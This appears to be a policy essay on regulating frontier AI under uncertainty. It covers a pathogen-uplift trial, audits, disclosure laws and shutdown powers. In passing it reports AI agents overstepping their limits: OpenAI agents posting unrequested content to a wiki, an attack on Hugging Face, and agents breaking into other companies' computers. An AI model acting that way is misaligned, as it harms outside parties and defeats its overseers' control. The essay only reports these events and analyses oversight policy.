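The best direct evidence against the fear of AI-assisted pathogens is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

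This trial avoids a weakness of tests in which a model answers experts' questions, because participants had to do the physical work themselves. Over 90 percent failed whether or not they had a model, which suggests that practical skill is still a serious barrier. The result should somewhat reassure anyone who expected chatbots to turn beginners into competent virologists by 2025.

But with only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out a large effect. By a standard calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models may have made success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences.

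The trial by Hong and colleagues is also out of date, because it used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released far more capable ones. The participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. These limits are reasons to repeat the trial with current models and more people, but the result is still some evidence of safety.

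### Alarms that looked overstated

Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. Some did appear, including a January robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary, which he won easily. In December, Meta reported that AI-generated content had made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. That figure is Meta's account of its own platforms, and it does not measure private messages or the effect on voters. Still, if deepfakes had swung a major election, journalists and losing candidates would have been eager to prove it, so the lack of a documented case is fairly good evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

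The fakes from Kosovo in 2026 don't reverse that judgment. They show that people keep making political deepfakes, not that voters believe them.

GPT-2 is a less clear case of a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was wrong about GPT-2, which wrote too poorly to help propagandists much, but less wrong about language models in general. Atherton's list includes covert campaigns in which accounts linked to China reportedly used ChatGPT to influence American debates about AI policy, and OpenAI's agents later filled a wiki with unrequested posts.

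The precaution also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full model and could study the smaller versions in the meantime. Critics can fairly say that the announcement made later warnings easier to dismiss, and Casado still cites GPT-2 to dismiss them. But a government that treated every new model as OpenAI treated this one would have delayed some harmless models by several months, which is a much smaller mistake than banning them.

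## Which forms of review the arguments support

If a model is harmless, requiring its developer to fill in a form is a smaller mistake than delaying the model for months. A government with weak evidence of danger can therefore do something useful by choosing a measure that does little damage if the danger isn't real.

### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues define substantive regulation as limits on what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation as limits on how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. For AI, forbidding the release of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would be substantive regulation, while requiring its developer to test for that ability and report the result would be process regulation.

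The arguments support requiring testing and reporting now, while a model's risks are unknown, because these produce the missing knowledge. The same ignorance can justify postponing a ban, which may sacrifice the model's benefits without preventing any harm.

The second half of this argument also needs the premise that there is some plausible danger to learn about and that somebody would act on the findings. Without that premise, ignorance would support a reporting duty for most new software, since its long-term effects are also unknown, and few people want to audit all of it. For frontier AI the danger doesn't have to be very probable. In the earlier worked example, a $10 million programme of testing and reporting was worth its cost if the chance of a $100 billion harm was above about 0.07 percent.

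The two kinds of rule also overlap. A rule that a developer must finish a three-month test before releasing a model also bans release for those three months. A duty to document how staff would shut a model down is process regulation, but a duty to have a working shutdown system limits which models the company may run.

Casper and colleagues use the distinction to defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, which they admit are poor proxies for danger. A ban that relies on a poor proxy may stop useful models, whereas a registration rule would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible". But this defense addresses only the error of including harmless models. A register based on these thresholds would also miss the small but dangerous models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047.

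### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for governments that want more evidence about AI. They fall into four groups:

- One creates an institution, a national institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice.
- Nine require documentation. Developers would register frontier models, describe their intended uses, assess their risks, have an independent party assess them too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. They would also report on monitoring after release, security, computing resources and any shutdown procedures.
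- Two give the documents consequences. The public would see redacted versions and regulators the full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors.
- Three cover labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt reports of incidents.

Companies have an incentive to leave their engineers' worries unrecorded, and letting courts compare companies' documents is meant to counter it. If every developer had to record these worries, a company with few records would look careless next to the others. This would give developers a reason to compete on safety, but only for harms that somebody can bring to court.

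When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none had adopted that objective, and none fully required independent risk assessments. The European Union had fully met nine of the 15 objectives and partly met five. The United States had met one, by setting up an AI safety institute.

### Seven measures from light to heavy

The table ranks the main forms of oversight roughly by burden. The order can vary, since a thorough audit may be more burdensome than a quick test.

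| Measure | Main cost | What it reveals | How easily a government can reverse it | Evidence of danger it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and disclosure | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Which models exist and what developers say about them | Easily, though published information stays public | A plausible hazard |
| Incident reporting | Keeping logs and investigating failures | Harms and near misses that the developer has noticed | Easily | A plausible hazard |
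| Whistleblower protection | Handling complaints, some of them mistaken | Problems that managers conceal | Easily | A plausible hazard |
| Outside audit | Fees and access to confidential systems | Whether developers do what they claim | Fairly easily, though auditors will want to keep the work | A hazard serious enough to justify the fees |
| Testing before release | Testers' time and delay | What the model can do | Fairly easily, but nobody recovers the lost time | Signs that models are nearing a dangerous ability |
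| Licensing | Longer delay, and the exclusion of firms that cannot qualify | Whatever applicants have to prove | With difficulty, because licence holders benefit from keeping rivals out | Good evidence that some models are dangerous |
| Moratorium | The benefits of every model held back | Little about the models, unless researchers use the time | Quickly in law, but staff and investment may have gone elsewhere | Strong evidence of a grave danger that lighter measures cannot contain |

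The lighter measures reveal different things, so one cannot replace another. An incident report contains only what the developer has noticed and understood. OpenAI's staff missed the significance of early signs before the attack on Hugging Face, so a reporting duty might not have helped, but an outside auditor reading the logs might have recognized the problem. A whistleblower can reveal what managers are hiding, but not something that everybody in the company has missed.

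Audits also need standards. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Lofgren made much the same objection to SB 1047 two years earlier. The objection is a good reason to write standards, but developers and auditors are more likely to write them if a law gives them a deadline.

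Licensing auditors is much less restrictive than licensing developers. In November 2026 a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended that California license auditors, who could lose their licences if they lacked skill or independence. Developers would have to undergo audits but would not need a general licence to build models. A proposed ballot measure would go further by creating a commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

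### Four objections to process rules

Small firms may find even light rules expensive. If the documents, tests and audits cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 20 percent for one with $10 million. Schruers adds that different rules in every state would be especially hard on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from the strictest states. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, told legislators that audits are costly and that the audit industry is still developing.

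Casper and colleagues reply that process rules cost much less than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to assess risks and release models in stages. This shows that large developers can afford the work, but not that small ones can. A better reply is to exempt small firms. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill on frontier AI, would have covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would have put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Such an exemption spares most small firms the burden, but it misses any dangerous model that one of them builds.

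Taxpayers bear part of the cost too. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that a public list of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill. That is much less than the $200 million a year for reviewing 40 models in the earlier example, but keeping a list of auditors does not include testing any models.

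Opponents also fear that disclosure rules lead to stricter ones. Events in California give this fear some support. The state required disclosure in September 2025, set up a system for auditors a year later, and by November 2026 had official proposals for compulsory audits and emergency shutdowns. Casper and colleagues answer that disclosure cannot produce stricter rules by itself, because lawmakers still have to find the evidence persuasive. In California, much of that evidence came from the break-ins of 2026, which would have alarmed people even without a disclosure law.

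Rules do not always become stricter, either. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Still, Casper and colleagues assume that lawmakers will judge new evidence sensibly, but one alarming report may lead to a bad law, particularly if the public never hears about tests that found nothing.

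A third objection is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI supported both of California's 2026 audit laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The company may sincerely want oversight, but it can also pay for compliance more easily than a new rival can. Auditors also depend on the large companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, telling a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

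California's laws address only part of this problem. A state-designated auditor may accept a market fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. No auditor may staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months. These rules keep a company from buying a good report outright, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Newsom's experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. That would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, provided the officials who make the assignments are themselves independent.

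An audit may also reassure people too much. Suppose 20 percent of models are dangerous, and a superficial audit passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 80 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 17 percent chance of being dangerous. If its developer then relaxes its safeguards, the audit may have made people less safe. Migineishvili and colleagues describe a related criticism, that regulating risks in advance can obscure the harms that are hardest to measure. California's November proposals concern only catastrophic risk, so a model could pass every test they require and still discriminate against job applicants. The proposals' supporters say that auditors trained to look for catastrophes will later assess other harms more easily.

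The best protection against false reassurance is to say exactly what an audit examined. California requires each audit report to describe its limitations. Its law on expert auditors also requires the state to announce that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any model. These statements help careful readers, but a company's advertisements will probably mention only that it passed the audit.

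### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires anyone to prove that a model has caused harm before developers or auditors must comply.

| Law or agreement | Main requirements | When it applies | Does it require proof of harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, assess risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | No, but some incidents count only if someone is injured |
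| California SB 813 | The state designates expert auditors, whom developers may choose to hire | The state must publish its criteria by May 2027 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register, stay independent and keep records | Unregistered auditors may not work from 2029 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | No |
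| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document all such models; test the most capable, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 | No |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026 | No, and nobody can enforce it in court |

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, forces major companies to disclose their safety protocols, according to Nolan (2025) in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*. According to the California Legislature's summary, developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty against developers that break the law. But the reports, including those about risks from a company's internal use of its models, are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn of a danger that outside researchers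 never hear about.

The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Developers have to plan for such events even though none has happened. But one category of incident they must report, loss of control, applies only when it causes death or bodily injury, so it doesn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody. Newsom's experts would expand incident reporting and shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

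Neither of the 2026 acts requires developers to undergo an audit. The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement. It instead encourages audits by making the fact that one took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case when someone sues over harm from an AI model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning of that phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, developers will have a reason to hire auditors and to prefer lenient ones.

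On 18 September, nine days after signing the two acts, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out sooner and asked for the expert recommendations. The recommendations have no legal force, but adopting them would bring California's rules much closer to substantive regulation. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors without human input. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said he had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office.

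In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were debating similar bills that called for published safety protocols and annual outside audits. The RAISE Act that New York adopted follows SB 53 closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires developers to register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

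The European rules go further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The White House accord covers only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the companies that signed it. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". An external auditor could still reveal a great deal, but a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord.

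Federal action had not displaced these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House then proposed a national framework, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

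Federal pressure has still affected what states do, even on process rules limited to the largest developers. Utah's HB 286 consisted largely of the light measures in the table, such as published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It cleared a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

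The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues would call most of these obligations process regulation, so the bill uses "substantive" differently than they do. One of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

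The case for a single national law is partly about cost. Schruers's group estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of reporting rules for a few frontier developers. The complaint that state definitions conflict is more convincing, and Congress could address it by setting one standard at least as strict as the states' own.

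### A new model and one worrying test

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is more capable than any on the market. No customer has used it yet, so nobody has recorded an incident involving it. Then one of the developer's tests suggests that the model would help a novice make a pathogen.

Before the test, experts put the chance that the model gives real help at 5 percent. The test detects real help 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. The worrying result raises the chance of real help to about 30 percent. If the model does help, releasing it would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that costs $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. The expected loss from release is therefore about $30 million.

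Immediate release has an expected cost of $30 million, while withholding the model would cost society $50 million in lost benefits, so this result alone does not justify withholding it. But an outside team could repeat the test for $5 million, including the cost of the delay. If the second result were also worrying, the chance of real help would rise to about 77 percent and the expected loss from release to $77 million, enough to justify withholding the model. Repeating the test, and withholding the model only if the second result is also worrying, has an expected cost of about $26 million, which is less than that of immediate release.

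A filter on dangerous biology questions might do better than either. If it cost $10 million and removed 90% of the danger, the expected cost of releasing the model with the filter would be about $13 million. These figures assume that the filter works and that the two tests' errors are independent. If both teams used the same flawed questions, they would learn much less from the second test.

People on different sides of the dispute would use the result differently:

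- Casado would keep to existing law and ask for more research on marginal risk. He might welcome a second test but has not proposed making anyone run it.
- Lofgren, on her 2024 position, would support a public report and protection for staff who disclosed the result. She would probably oppose a ban based on one test.
- Casper and colleagues would also have the developer register the model and get an independent assessment. They could accept postponing a ban until the results were clearer.
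- Steel's idea of proportionality favours the filter over a ban, if the filter meets the government's safety target and has no equally grave side effects.
- A supporter of the Wingspread Statement would keep the model in the laboratory until the developer had shown that it was safe.

Only the last of these positions would withhold the model based on the first test. Most of the others have reason to want a second test by outsiders, but they disagree about whether the law should require it and whether the developer may sell the model while waiting for the result. A legislature could require the second test without deciding which theory of risk is right, but it would have to choose one when deciding what should follow a bad result on that test.

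### Triggers, review dates and sunset clauses

A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that brings a stricter rule into force. In the example, the law could require the developer to filter the model's answers after two independent worrying results, and to withhold the model if the filter fails.

A trigger works only if people can tell when a model has met it. OpenAI's "critical" risk level was open to dispute even after the events of July 2026. A clearer rule would name the test, who runs it, the score that meets the trigger, and what happens then. The test would also need more participants than the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had.

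California's proposed shutdown power would let officials act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would apply at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. These limits reduce the harm a mistaken shutdown would do. But no shutdown order could reliably stop a model whose weights are already public.

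A review date makes officials reconsider a rule but does not end it. SB 813 directs the state to review its criteria for auditors "regularly" and update them as technology and standards change, but a fixed date would be harder to ignore. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. For instance, if developers learned to build dangerous models with little computing power, adjusting the 10²⁶ threshold would not be enough, and legislators might need to select models by tested ability instead.

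A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to show that the rule is still useful, whereas under an ordinary law opponents have to win a vote to repeal it. A sunset clause might have removed the American warning label on saccharin long before 2000. But it can also end a good rule because legislators are deadlocked, and a company that expects a rule to lapse may put off the expensive changes it requires.

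The right period depends partly on how fast the technology changes. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House proposal that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, objected to a three-year limit of this kind because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If he is right, three years is also a long time to leave a testing rule unchanged. A legislature could review the technical details every year and let the testing duty expire after three years.

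Whistleblower protection needs no expiry date, since it imposes little burden and remains useful whichever danger turns out to be real. A moratorium should end soon, perhaps after six months, because it withholds more benefits the longer it lasts. Its supporters should also say at the start what research they expect during that time and which results would allow the models to go on sale.
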